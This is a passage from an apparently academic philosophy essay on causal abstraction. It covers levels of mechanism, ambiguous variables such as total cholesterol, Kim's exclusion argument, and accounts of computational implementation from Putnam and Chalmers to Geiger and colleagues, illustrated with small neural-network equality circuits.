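H1 and H2 are plausibly parts of one device. H1 responds when the first object has the larger value and H2 when the second does, so together they detect any difference. K1 to K4 are also working parts, although the circuit has no variable for them. For example, on the input (1,1,1,0), holding K2 at 0 lowers the output from 0.01 to 0 and changes the verdict to "alike".

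The formal conditions also permit groups that contain idle parts. Suppose we add a unit H5 that copies X1 but sends its activation nowhere. We can put H5 in the same group as H1 and H2 and let the map to B1 ignore it. The circuit is still a constructive abstraction, because the definition covers interventions on whole groups, not on H5 alone. Craver's test would exclude H5, since nothing we do to it affects the answer. We could fix this case by allowing only the smallest groups that work.

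Scattered groups are harder to exclude. If we merge H2 and H3 into a single variable that keeps both their values, the result is still a constructive abstraction, even though the two units belong to different comparisons. Matched interlevel experiments would not exclude the pair either, because it passes them when H2 and H3 are both working parts. Both theories need an outside answer to the question of when several things make up a further thing, which Craver and colleagues explicitly set aside.

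Grouping sometimes helps. Switching off one kidney may have no visible effect, but switching off both has a large one, and a single high-level variable can stand for the pair. Causal abstraction handles the bottom bracket less well. A network's weights are like the bracket in that changing their signs can ruin the output, but no input changes them. A causal model builds the weights into its mechanisms instead of treating them as variables, so they belong to no group, whereas Craver's view still counts stable structures like the bracket as components.

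### Less detail at the same level

In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes adopts a distinction that helps explain why some abstractions don't go up a level. *Vertical* abstraction leaves out lower levels, as when neuroscientists explain how a group of neurons encodes a signal without mentioning the neurons' ion channels. *Horizontal* abstraction leaves out details within a level. For example, a connectome maps which neurons send signals to which others and omits their shapes and sizes, but it is still about neurons.

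Constructive abstraction includes both kinds, so the formal relation alone doesn't show whether a more abstract model describes larger things or the same things in less detail. Turning Y into C is horizontal, and so is merging crimson and scarlet into red to explain why a bird pecked. Value merge never leads from parts to a whole. Variable merge and marginalisation sometimes do, but marginalisation may also just remove an idle unit such as H5.

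Conversely, a model can gain detail without mentioning any parts. Fuentes gives the example of cooking, where the whole person performs every step. A causal model that goes straight from ingredients to meal is an abstraction of one with a variable for each step. But mixing the dough is not a part of the cook, and Fuentes does not count this kind of analysis as mechanistic in the standard sense. Craver's process view makes this exclusion harder to justify, because mixing lies causally between the ingredients and the meal. The step-by-step model is at a lower level according to both causal abstraction and causal betweenness, but not according to the older idea of a mechanism as a thing with working parts.

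### Variables spread over every part

The difference is greatest when we allow translations. In the earlier variant of the equality circuit, D1 tests whether the first pair matches, but D2 computes the answer without it. Like blood flow in Craver's example, D1 changes with the task but doesn't affect the result, so it would fail both versions of his test for being a component.

Yet this variant translates into the original circuit, where B1 always has the same value as D1 and does affect the answer. In the variant, setting B1 corresponds to setting D1 and also changing D2's mechanism, and only the change to D2's mechanism affects the answer. It would therefore be wrong to infer from abstraction-under-translation that D1 is a working part. Levels of mechanism depend on what each variable does, and the two circuits differ in this even if they are equivalent as descriptions.

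Rotations raise a milder form of the problem. In the network that turns its two inputs by 20 degrees, each translated variable is spread over both hidden units. A mechanist can reply that Craver's components include properties and activities as well as things. The hidden layer would then be one part with two properties that researchers can change independently. That description is reasonable, but it means that two variables of the algorithm don't correspond to two parts of the network.

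Some philosophers and scientists think mechanistic explanation should allow for this. Cao and Yamins (2024), in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, defend certain neural networks as mechanistic models of the brain. They want a description abstract enough to leave out much biology but detailed enough to run, and they want researchers to map it onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain onto another's. Such a mapping may have to combine the activity of many cells, because neurons in two animals don't correspond one to one.

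Strictly requiring separate parts would exclude most of the cases in trained networks that interest researchers. Geiger and colleagues think variables are typically spread over overlapping sets of units. Constructive abstraction without translation comes closest to levels of mechanism, but it is the version trained networks are least likely to satisfy.

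## Are the levels it relates in the world or only in our models?

Causal abstraction partly fits both Marr's levels and levels of mechanism. A third view is that it formalises neither, because it is only a consistency relation between two models of one system. Geiger and colleagues give this view some support by defining implementation as a relation between mathematical objects.

A relation between models can still depend on the world. If the low-level model describes a system correctly, facts about the system determine which high-level models are consistent with it, and some natural candidates are not.

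### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol is one candidate high-level variable, and it is the example that motivated Rubenstein and colleagues' definition. Suppose a patient's risk score is LDL minus HDL, and a doctor sets the total to 200. The score is 100 if LDL is 150 and HDL is 50, but −100 if those amounts are swapped. Depending on the mixture, it can be anything from −200 to 200. A high-level model with an arrow from total cholesterol to risk must assign one score to a total of 200, and no single score is right for all the mixtures.

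Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention *ambiguous* when it fixes a variable like total cholesterol but leaves open the values of its components, LDL and HDL. They compare two imaginary cases in which each component can be low or high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease, case 1 | Chance of heart disease, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
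| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With the assumed frequencies, about 48% of the population in case 1 has heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower that to 10% or raise it to 80%. One drug might reach the medium total by raising HDL and another by raising LDL, but a randomised trial of either drug wouldn't show that its result depended on which one was raised.

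In case 2 both ways of reaching a medium total have the same effect on heart disease, so total cholesterol is a good causal variable for it. But Spirtes and Scheines include a second disease, which depends only on HDL and has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium still has no definite effect on that disease. A model with only total cholesterol and heart disease is an abstraction in case 2, but it stops being one if we add the second disease.

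### Which interventions do we permit?

Restricting the interventions can also make total cholesterol a valid high-level variable. Suppose the risk score is again LDL minus HDL, but every available diet produces three parts of LDL to one part of HDL. A total of 200 then means 150 LDL and 50 HDL, and the score is always half the total. If every diet instead produces one part of LDL to three parts of HDL, the score is minus half the total. Each rule gives an exact transformation of the same low-level model, under its own list of interventions. Raising total cholesterol is dangerous under the first rule and protective under the second. The rules don't contradict each other, because they concern different diets, but anyone who saw the two high-level models without their lists of interventions would think they did.

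This requirement is stricter than some definitions of causation. Woodward (2018) compares two definitions in *Explanatory Autonomy*. Under the weaker one, X causes Y if *some* intervention that changes X also changes Y. The stronger one requires two values of X such that *all* interventions that change X from the first to the second change Y in the same way. Woodward mostly uses the weaker definition but thinks neither is more correct.

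If we extend both definitions to probabilities, total cholesterol in case 1 satisfies even the stronger one. A low total can change to a high one in only one way, and that change lowers the probability of heart disease from 0.4 to 0.3. Abstraction requires this kind of agreement for every value of the total, and it fails for the medium value. So a variable can count as a cause and still be excluded from a correct high-level model, unless we limit the interventions.

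### Abstractions without a ladder

The abstractions of a system don't have to form a ladder, which is how people usually picture levels, with physics at the bottom and perhaps sociology at the top. In the equality circuit, we can marginalise B2, so that C depends on B1, A3 and A4, or marginalise B1 and keep B2. Both results are constructive abstractions of the full circuit, and both simplify further to the two-variable chain from input to output. But if A1 to A4 stand for the same inputs in both models, neither model is a constructive abstraction of the other. Besides the inputs and C, the first model contains only B1, which can't represent B2 because A3 and A4 don't affect it.

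Some philosophers reject talk of levels altogether for similar reasons. Robertson and Wilson (2024) report in the collection *Levels of Explanation* that Markus Eronen would replace explanatory levels with the more specific notions of scale and composition. Angela Potochnik argues in the same collection that explanations of the same thing seldom form a hierarchy. An explanation becomes more general by leaving out details, so if two explanations leave out different details, each is more general than the other in one respect and we can't rank them.

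Potochnik's main example is research on why some people tend to be aggressive. Neuroscientists look for neural pathways, geneticists for genes, and sociologists for social influences. Genes influence neural pathways but don't compose them, and social surroundings are another influence. She thinks philosophers have missed this because they invent their low-level explanations. Putnam, for instance, compared two explanations of why a square peg won't go through a round hole, one based on geometry and the other on the positions of the peg's atoms. But no scientist studies the exact atomic structure of a particular peg.

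Causal abstraction can accommodate most of this. One large model could contain the genes, the pathways and the social influences. The geneticist's model and the sociologist's would then be abstractions of it that marginalise different variables, and neither would be higher than the other.

Potochnik objects that philosophers draw vertical lines between levels in their diagrams without justifying them. This objection is harder to apply to trained neural networks, because researchers study both the units and the proposed algorithm of a single network, and they state which groups of units correspond to which variables. A map from units to variables partly justifies such a line if it passes the tests described in an earlier section.

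### Realism about levels

Christian List takes the opposite side in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022). He says a level can be a way of grouping possibilities, a language, a set of entities or a set of facts. The first two concern how we describe the world, and the last two concern the world itself. List prefers facts to entities, partly because it is unclear which level an entity belongs to when, like a computer, it has both physical and computational properties. He also accepts that levels may be only partly ordered. For example, biology and geology may both be above physics without either being above the other.

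He gives two arguments that levels of description correspond to levels of reality. The first is formal and starts with the sets of sentences in a language, such as that of chemistry, that are consistent and as large as possible. Each set describes one way the world could be, as completely as the language allows. If we can translate all the sentences of chemistry into physics while preserving their logical relations, each complete physical description determines a complete chemical one. The chemical facts then *supervene* on the physical facts, meaning that they can't differ unless the physical facts do.

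This construction works for any language, however arbitrary, so it can't show that some levels are more than ways of speaking. Robertson and Wilson make the related complaint that if a level is only a less detailed description, dropping decimal places from a measurement would produce a new one. Facts about total cholesterol also meet List's formal conditions for a higher level, because the total supervenes on LDL and HDL, and every total corresponds to at least one mixture of them. But in case 1 we can't reliably predict from those facts what an intervention will do.

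List's second argument resembles a well-known defence of scientific realism. He thinks it would be almost a miracle if science worked so well by dividing its subject matter into levels and nothing in reality matched the division. This argument is more persuasive, but it supports only the levels that contribute to that success. Causal abstraction helps identify those levels because it requires a high-level model to predict the effects of interventions, which a model can fail to do.

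For this to work, the system must satisfy what Woodward calls *conditional irrelevance*. Low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if they affect it but make no further difference once we fix the values of the high-level variables. In case 2 of the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL both affect heart disease, but their mixture doesn't matter once we fix total cholesterol, whereas in case 1 it still does. In the thirteen-unit network, the activations (1,0) and (0,1) of H1 and H2 both correspond to B1 = 0, and exchanging one for the other never changes the output.

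We can't make conditional irrelevance hold just by defining a new variable. In case 2, the two ways of reaching a medium total must have exactly the same effect on heart disease, and whether they do depends on cholesterol and hearts, not on our choice of model. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a standard assumption in causal inference excludes such coincidences, so they have to modify it to allow for variables like this one.

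Woodward is not a realist about layers, though. He calls his reading of levels "very deflationary" because he treats talk of levels only as a way to make local claims about conditional independence. He uses the idea to defend the *autonomy* of high-level explanations, meaning that they can explain well without the details below them.

Woodward judges explanations partly by how many questions they answer about what would have happened if conditions had been different. Brad Weslake and Laura Franklin-Hall argued against his earlier work that, if we ignore the limits of human calculation, fundamental physics always answers more of these questions, so it should always give the better explanation.

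Woodward replies that an explanation must actually display how the outcome depends on its causes. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, even though he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. The later theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained superconductivity by showing what it depends on. Woodward insists that the difference between giving a derivation and claiming that one exists is objective. Even so, which explanations people can give depends partly on what they can calculate. Conditional irrelevance doesn't depend on what people can calculate. Someone who could run the whole thirteen-unit network in her head would still find that (1,0) and (0,1) have the same effect.

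The most plausible position lies between List's and Potochnik's. Once someone has chosen the variables, the outcomes and the permitted interventions, the system determines whether the high-level model is consistent with the low-level one. Some of these choices are ours, as when a researcher considers only activations that inputs produce, and some reflect the world, as when only certain diets exist. But the theory doesn't require reality as a whole to come in layers. Weslake makes a similar point about causation in his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, where he criticises the economist James Heckman for inferring that causality is in the mind because models are. A causal claim may make sense only relative to a model's variables, but its truth depends on what would happen under the interventions that the model represents.

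### Kim's exclusion argument

Even if high-level variables can belong to correct causal models, Jaegwon Kim's *causal exclusion argument* gives a reason to doubt that they cause anything. Suppose a physical state P causes a later physical state P*, and a mental state M supervenes on P. Since P is enough to produce P*, M seems to make no causal contribution. M could be a second, redundant cause, but philosophers find it hard to believe that every mental cause is redundant.

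Michael Baumgartner developed a version of the exclusion argument for interventionist theories of causation, and Vera Hoffmann-Kolss examines it in the same collection. To test whether M causes P*, we should change M while holding other possible causes of P* fixed. One of these is P, but M supervenes on P, so we can't change M while holding P fixed. M therefore fails the test, as does every other variable that supervenes on variables with the same effects.

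The usual reply, due to Woodward, is that we needn't hold fixed the variables on which M supervenes. Hoffmann-Kolss argues that this rule exempts too many variables. Suppose people take an ineffective pill with a large glass of water, and the water relieves their headaches. We need to hold the water fixed, or the pill will seem to work. But any variable trivially supervenes on itself, and therefore on any set that contains it. Whether someone takes the pill supervenes on the pair "pill and water", so under Woodward's rule we needn't hold the water fixed.

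Exempting only the variables necessary to such a set doesn't help either. We can define a variable D that equals 1 if someone takes both the pill and the water or neither, and 0 otherwise. D and the water together determine whether the person took the pill, but neither does so alone. That makes the water necessary to the set, so this rule exempts it too.

Causal abstraction needs no exemption because it keeps M and P in separate models, as it does with wholes and their parts. Hoffmann-Kolss notes that separating them isn't quite enough under Woodward's original definition, because an ideal intervention on M must also be independent of causes outside the model. But a hard intervention in causal abstraction only replaces a mechanism within its own model, and the map between the models specifies which change to P accompanies a change to M.

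The theory also provides a counterexample to one form of the exclusion principle. In Weslake's version, if one causal model completely explains an event, no model with distinct variables also explains it. The mechanisms of the thirteen units completely explain the network's output. The equality circuit also explains the output, in terms of whether the pairs match, and the two models' predictions agree for every intervention that the map covers. The principle is therefore false of this network, unless we deny that the circuit explains the output.

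This shows that high-level and low-level causal claims are compatible, but not that the high level has causal power of its own. Every intervention on B1 works by setting H1 and H2, and the units' mechanisms are enough to produce whatever follows. Kim could accept the consistency equation and add that B1 merely tracks the real causes. Someone who thinks that causing is making a difference under intervention will reply that B1 makes a difference to C, which is enough to make it a cause. That won't satisfy someone who thinks a cause must also produce its effect, and the equation is compatible with both views.

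Causal abstraction does narrow the dispute in one way, because it requires more than supervenience. Total cholesterol in case 1 satisfies supervenience as well as B1 does. A defender of mental causation therefore has to show that mental variables, like B1, give consistent predictions however they are realised, in this case by the brain.

### Levels as sets of questions

Lorenz and Tull offer the most general account of what these abstractions have in common. They separate a model's diagram, which specifies how its variables and mechanisms connect, from the values and functions that fill it in. They also add a list of *queries*, or questions we can put to the model. One query is how the outputs depend on the inputs. Another is how they depend on the inputs when we also set B1 but leave its value open.

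An abstraction pairs each high-level query with one or more low-level queries and provides maps from low-level to high-level values. For each high-level query, converting values before answering must give the same result as converting them afterwards, as in Rubenstein and colleagues' equation. Category theorists call a family of maps with this property a *natural transformation*.

The list of queries determines how much the abstraction requires. If the list contains only the query about inputs and outputs, the models need only match in behaviour. If the list includes settings of the intermediate variables, we get constructive abstraction. The mechanism-level notion from an earlier section goes further by comparing the parts of the diagrams as well as the answers to queries. So the claim that one model is at a higher level than another is incomplete until we specify which questions both models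 must answer. Robertson and Wilson make a similar point informally by treating a level of explanation as a class of answers to "why" or "how" questions.

The definition doesn't require either model to be causal, since interventions are only one kind of query. Lorenz and Tull take first steps towards applying it to quantum circuits, with a classical causal model as the high-level description. Under this definition, the notion of level doesn't depend on size, on parts and wholes, or even on causation.

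List also uses category theory, but for a different purpose. In his framework, levels are points, and an arrow from one level to another means that the second is higher. Each level has a trivial arrow to itself, and arrows combine into longer ones. There is at most one arrow from any level to any other, so the system records only which levels are above which. In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz describe it as a class with an ordering and extend it with more tools from category theory.

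Causal abstraction doesn't satisfy List's condition that there is at most one arrow from one level to another. The equality circuit is an abstraction of itself when every variable is matched to itself. It is also an abstraction of itself when the two pairs are exchanged, so that A1 and A2 correspond to A3 and A4, and B1 corresponds to B2. Both maps satisfy the consistency equation, but they relate B1 to different pairs. So knowing that one model is an abstraction of another isn't enough to identify which low-level variables correspond to which high-level ones.

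## What does it take for a system to implement an algorithm?

A child who solves the hierarchical equality task may compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results, as the equality circuit does. Psychologists who propose this are claiming that her brain *implements* the circuit, meaning that it physically carries out the computation. Philosophers tried to define implementation long before anyone studied causal abstraction, and found that the most natural definition makes such claims true of almost everything.

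### Rocks and walls

That definition goes back to Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s, and philosophers now call it the *simple mapping account*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a system performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that the physical transitions mirror the computational ones. If the computation goes from state 1 to state 2, then whenever the system is in a physical state matched to state 1, it must go into one matched to state 2. *Computation in Context* (2024) says the account is appealing because it uses only the familiar notion of a structure-preserving map and works for many kinds of computational model.

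Putnam himself turned against the view that having a mind is a matter of implementing the right *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs his argument from an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, so that in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. We can find the same sequence in a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam argued that an ordinary object never returns to exactly the same physical state, because signals from its changing surroundings affect it. We can therefore let s1 stand for all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 for those of the second minute, and so on up to s7. If we match s1, s3, s5 and s7 to A and the others to B, the rock goes through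 ABABABA too. A different matching works for any other automaton without inputs, so the rock implements them all, and on the view Putnam rejected it would have a mind.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address from 1990, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so the wall is running WordStar. A big enough wall runs every program, including any that the brain runs. (Philosophers often cite the argument from his 1992 book, *The Rediscovery of the Mind*.)

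Searle thought that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall but would leave a deeper problem unsolved. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but not of just any material, because we define carburettors by their physical effects. We define computers by the 0s and 1s that we assign to their states, and we can assign those to anything. Searle concluded that computation exists only relative to someone who interprets the system, so scientists could not discover it in a physical system as they discovered that hearts pump blood.

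### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that Putnam's matching covers only what the rock happened to do. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state outside the matching. An automaton may also have states that don't occur on a particular run. If its rules include "C is followed by D", an implementing system needs a state that would lead to D if it occurred, and Putnam's construction provides none. The same gap allows Beckers and Halpern's models of the tides and the cash register to count as abstractions of each other when the only permitted intervention is doing nothing.

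Chalmers therefore requires *strong conditionals*, under which a system in any state we match to A must go into one we match to B, however it got there. But he then shows that Putnam's argument still works with a small change. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's successive states to a run of the automaton. If that run omits some state, we match the omitted state to the clock's first state with the dial at 2, and continue from there. We repeat this until every state of the automaton has a match. All the strong conditionals now hold, and clocks and dials are easy to find, since even marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

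Automata with inputs are harder to imitate because the next state also depends on the input. But it's enough to add a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, since we can then match each sequence to the state the automaton would reach after receiving it. Chalmers imagines one device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that tests whether the number is prime but outputs 0 either way. If we attach a dial and a memory to the first device, it counts as implementing the prime tester. Similarly, two people who behaved alike would implement the same automata if each carried a dial and a video camera.

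Chalmers attributes the problem to the automaton's states having no internal structure. He instead uses a *combinatorial state automaton*, whose states are lists of components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each component has its own update rule, which may depend on the other components and the input. An implementing system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

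This defeats the memory trick. Suppose each of three regions keeps a record of the inputs. Each region only adds the new input to its own record, whatever records the other two hold, but the automaton's rule for that component will usually require a result that depends on the other two as well. The trick works only if every region copies the complete records of all three at every step. Such a system triples in size each time and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so no real object could do this for long. Chalmers thinks that even this imaginary system shouldn't count as an implementation, but admits that his definition includes it. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, or requiring the states to be causally relevant, but leaves the details open.

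Chalmers also worries that it may be too strict to require a separate physical region for each component of an automaton's state. A computer with virtual memory can store a value wherever there is free space, so no fixed region holds it. Dropping the requirement would be worse, because we could then define each component by an arbitrary map from the state of the whole system. Anything that implemented an automaton with unstructured states would also implement the corresponding structured one. Chalmers instead considers a two-stage definition, in which the system implements a complicated automaton region by region, and that automaton bears a suitable mathematical relation to the simpler automaton we want to say the system implements. He doesn't specify the relation.

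### Implementation as abstraction-under-translation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues propose a definition with a similar shape. Let L be a causal model of the system, H a causal model of the algorithm, and 𝒞 a class of permitted translations, such as all linear maps or all reversible ones. Then:

L implements H, relative to 𝒞, exactly if H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L) for some translation τ in 𝒞.

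In other words, H must be an abstraction-under-translation of L, with the translation taken from 𝒞.

Chalmers requires a system's causal organisation to mirror the automaton's formal organisation. The consistency equation specifies what counts as mirroring and which interventions it must hold for. It also allows the system to contain more detail than the algorithm, because constructive abstraction defines which details we may ignore. Most importantly, Geiger and colleagues replace Chalmers's requirement of separate regions with a condition on operations. The operations that set the algorithm's variables must combine as hard interventions do, so that setting B1 doesn't affect B2 and the two can be set in either order with the same result.

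The difference affects cases like the network that stores its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Neither hidden unit holds either input, so the inputs have no separate regions and Chalmers's condition fails. But the rotated coordinates can be set independently, so the network does implement the algorithm if 𝒞 includes rotations. Analyses of trained networks usually need this flexibility. However, it also brings back the danger that Chalmers saw in maps from the whole state, and whether the definition avoids that danger depends on 𝒞. If 𝒞 is unrestricted, a recent theorem suggests that the definition may become trivial again.

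The definition answers part of Searle's objection because it concerns the effects of interventions, which makes an algorithm more like a carburettor than he allows. Once someone has specified L, H and 𝒞, whether a suitable τ exists doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the system. Searle could reply that the choice of 𝒞 is itself an interpretation. The definition also doesn't separate computers from other things. Every causal model implements itself, and Geiger and colleagues treat "computational model" as a category with clear examples but no sharp boundary. Chalmers similarly accepts that every system implements a one-state automaton, but he argues that this is harmless as long as few systems implement any given complex automaton.

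L is a model, so the definition also leaves open what makes it a correct model of a brain or a chip. Michael Rescorla, in *Computational Implementation* (2016), doubts that anyone can define the link between a physical system and a computation in simpler terms. He treats this link, physical realisation, as a primitive notion like cause or knowledge, which philosophers can clarify without reducing it to something else.

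### A circuit that skips a comparison

Geiger and colleagues test their definition on M*, the earlier variant of the equality circuit. In M*, D1 tests whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the answer directly from the inputs, and C copies D2. The translation renames D1 as B1 and replaces D2 with B2, which is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2. We can recover D2 because it is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2.

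| First pair | Second pair | D1 (= B1) | D2 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The translated circuit has the same mechanisms as the equality circuit. If the first pair matches, D1 is 1, and D2 is 1 exactly when the second pair also matches. If the first pair differs, D1 is 0, and D2 is 0 exactly when the second pair matches. In both cases, D1 equals D2 exactly when A3 equals A4, so B2 tests whether the second pair matches. C copies D2, which is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, so C compares B1 with B2.

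Now suppose we want to set B1 to 0. In the equality circuit, this leaves B2's test and C's comparison unchanged. We need changes to M* that have the same result:

1. B1 is D1 under another name, so D1 must become 0.
2. D2 must still be 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. B1 is now 0, so D2 must be 1 exactly when B2 is 0.
3. B2 is 0 exactly when A3 differs from A4, so D2's new mechanism is "1 if A3 differs from A4, and 0 otherwise".

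For the input (1,1,1,0), M* normally has D1 = 1, D2 = 0 and C = 0. After the intervention D1 is 0, D2 is 1 because A3 and A4 differ, and C is 1. This translates to B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1, which is also what the equality circuit gives when we set B1 to 0. (The paper prints the recipe for setting B1 to 1 instead, which leaves C at 0 on this input.)

The recipe also has to account for earlier interventions. If someone has already set B2 to 1, D2 no longer depends on A3 and A4 and tests only whether A1 equals A2, because B1 then equals B2 exactly when the first pair matches. Setting B1 to 0 now has to make D2 a constant 0. Geiger and colleagues point out such adjustments in a footnote. With them, the two settings give the same result in either order.

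### Does M* really implement the equality circuit?

By the definition, M* implements the equality circuit as long as 𝒞 contains this translation. The circuit correctly predicts the result of every operation that sets its variables, and someone could use it to control M* without error. Interchange interventions on the translated variables would also succeed every time. If we instead copied only D1 from one run to another, the output would never change, and interchange intervention accuracy for B1 would be 50%.

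But that failure is a reason to doubt the claim. D1 is the only variable in M* that holds the result of a comparison within a pair, and M* doesn't use it. M* doesn't make the final comparison either, since C just copies D2. Copying D2 amounts to a comparison only once we define B2 by comparing D1 with D2, and M* never compares them.

If we removed D1, M* would still produce the same answers in the same way, but it would no longer implement the equality circuit under any translation. A constructive abstraction needs at least one low-level state for every high-level state. The circuit has 128 states, but M*'s six remaining two-valued variables have only 64 combined states, and a translation can't add more. Whether M* implements the algorithm therefore depends on a part that influences nothing. Similarly, Chalmers's simple device became a prime tester when we attached a memory that it never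 read.

M* also doesn't specify how D2 gets its result. Suppose D2 contains smaller parts that compare A1 with A3, compare A2 with A4, and check whether the two results agree. These are the steps of the rival circuit, which gives the same answers. The whole system then implements the rival circuit without any translation, and it still implements the equality circuit with a translation. If a child's brain worked like this, a psychologist who wanted to know how the child reached her answers would surely choose the rival circuit as the explanation.

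Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people will deny that M* implements the circuit. They keep the definition anyway, as a minimal notion of implementation, and attribute the doubts to our standards for good explanations, especially the expectation that an explanation should predict behaviour in new cases. Their position is consistent, but it drops part of what people usually mean by "implements". Someone who says that a till adds by carrying normally means that carrying is how it gets the total. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions rules out M*, as expected, because no region holds B2, but it also rules out the network with rotated inputs. A better definition would have to include the rotated network and exclude M*.

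### Functions

Other philosophers would add a requirement that goes beyond causal structure. On Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of the digestive system do. The system's own function must be to process its inputs by rules that depend only on certain differences between them, not on what they are made of. A rock has no such function, so it doesn't compute. M* would presumably fail to implement the equality circuit on this account, because D1 plays no part in producing the answer.

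The account also explains how a system can compute incorrectly. If a computer programmed to compute one function malfunctions and gives a wrong answer, a purely causal theory implies that it correctly computed some other function. Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. If a network gives a wrong answer because it treats one pair of different objects as the same, then strictly it implements a circuit in which B2 makes the same mistake, not the equality circuit. They add that the equality circuit may still explain more, for instance if a larger system around the network treats the answer as an error and corrects it. This would use something close to Piccinini's functions to explain the network, but not to determine what it implements.

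We then need a theory of functions that doesn't depend on how people choose to interpret a system, or Searle's argument applies again. Piccinini and Neal Anderson's *robust mapping account* (2024) uses a condition that doesn't mention functions. It requires every physical state that we match to a computational state to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as that computational state is. A rock warming in the sun fails this condition if we match its successive temperatures to 0, 1, 0 and 1, because each temperature also indicates which 0 or which 1 the rock has reached.

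### Representations

On *semantic accounts*, only states that represent something can be computational states. Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak defend versions of this view, and Geiger and colleagues cite Rescorla for the claim that many computational explanations in cognitive science require a system to share the algorithm's representations. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to answer Putnam and Searle still allow a system to implement several complex automata at once. One argument for semantic accounts is that knowing what the system's states represent may let us tell which of these automata matters for its mental life.

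In causal abstraction, a semantic requirement would mean that an operation counts as setting a variable only if it acts on representations. Whether this excludes M* depends on what it takes to represent something. Geiger and colleagues count a state as representing a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. D1 carries information about whether the first pair matches, but M* doesn't use that information.

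Geiger and colleagues suggest that the *vehicle* of this content, or what carries it, could be the operation that sets B1 rather than a state of M*. When A1 and A2 match, setting B1 to 1 changes nothing in M*, so in a sense the circuit already represents the match. This keeps the claim consistent, but a defender of semantic accounts could fairly object that the circuit can't use an operation nobody has performed.

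A semantic requirement also risks circularity. Many philosophers hold that an internal state gets its content from its causal role. If we need the algorithm to identify that role, we can't use the content to choose between algorithms. The requirement therefore helps only if content depends at least partly on something other than causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another objection, that computer science and the mathematical theory of computation don't seem to presuppose representation. A circuit that detects errors in messages works the same way whether or not the messages mean anything.

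### Can we do without a definition?

Against the assumption behind all these accounts, Richmond (2022) argues in *How Computation Explains* that we can understand why computational explanations succeed without first defining what it is for a brain to compute. Scientists often borrow tools from other fields, such as fluid dynamics to model traffic jams. Hospital teams have similarly copied Formula 1 pit crews to improve how they hand over patients after surgery. Neither group needs a theory of what makes traffic a fluid or a handover a pit stop. Neuroscientists likewise borrow ideas such as algorithms, efficiency and recurrent connections from computer science because these help them describe the causes of behaviour.

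On this view, nobody needs the definition that Putnam argues against. But a similar objection is that if a computational model of a brain is only a model, it seems we could also give one of a rock and call it correct because some mapping exists. Richmond replies that this would be a problem for models of every kind, and that no one may defend a calculus model of the solar system merely on the grounds that some mapping makes it fit. Background knowledge also limits which mappings are acceptable. For example, a neuroscientist may let a term in her model of memory stand for synaptic strength only if synapses play the right causal role in memory.

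This account explains well why computational ideas are useful, and it avoids sorting the world into computers and other things. It is less helpful for choosing between the equality circuit and its rival, because both draw on the same ideas from computer science and give the same answers. Richmond agrees that computational explanations describe causal structure, but he leaves the question of when such a description is correct to a general theory of models. Abstraction-under-translation is a proposed answer to that question, and he could adopt it without deciding whether a brain is a computer.

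## Does every network implement every algorithm?

Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if every reversible map counts as a translation, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Putnam and Searle reached similar conclusions about rocks and walls, but their mappings are open to the objection that they ignored what the rock or wall would have done under other conditions. That objection doesn't apply here, because the translated network also gives the same answers as the algorithm under interventions.

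### A lookup table that passes for two algorithms

Consider a network with four inputs of 0 or 1 and a single hidden unit:

H = 8·X1 + 4·X2 + 2·X3 + X4

H gives each of the 16 inputs its own code from 0 to 15. For example, the code of (1,1,1,0) is 14. The output unit is a lookup table that returns 1 for the codes 0, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, and 0 for the others. (An ordinary network would need more layers to compute this table, but we can marginalise them.) These eight codes belong to the inputs with an even number of 1s, so the network always has the same output as the equality circuit, even though nothing in it compares the members of a pair.

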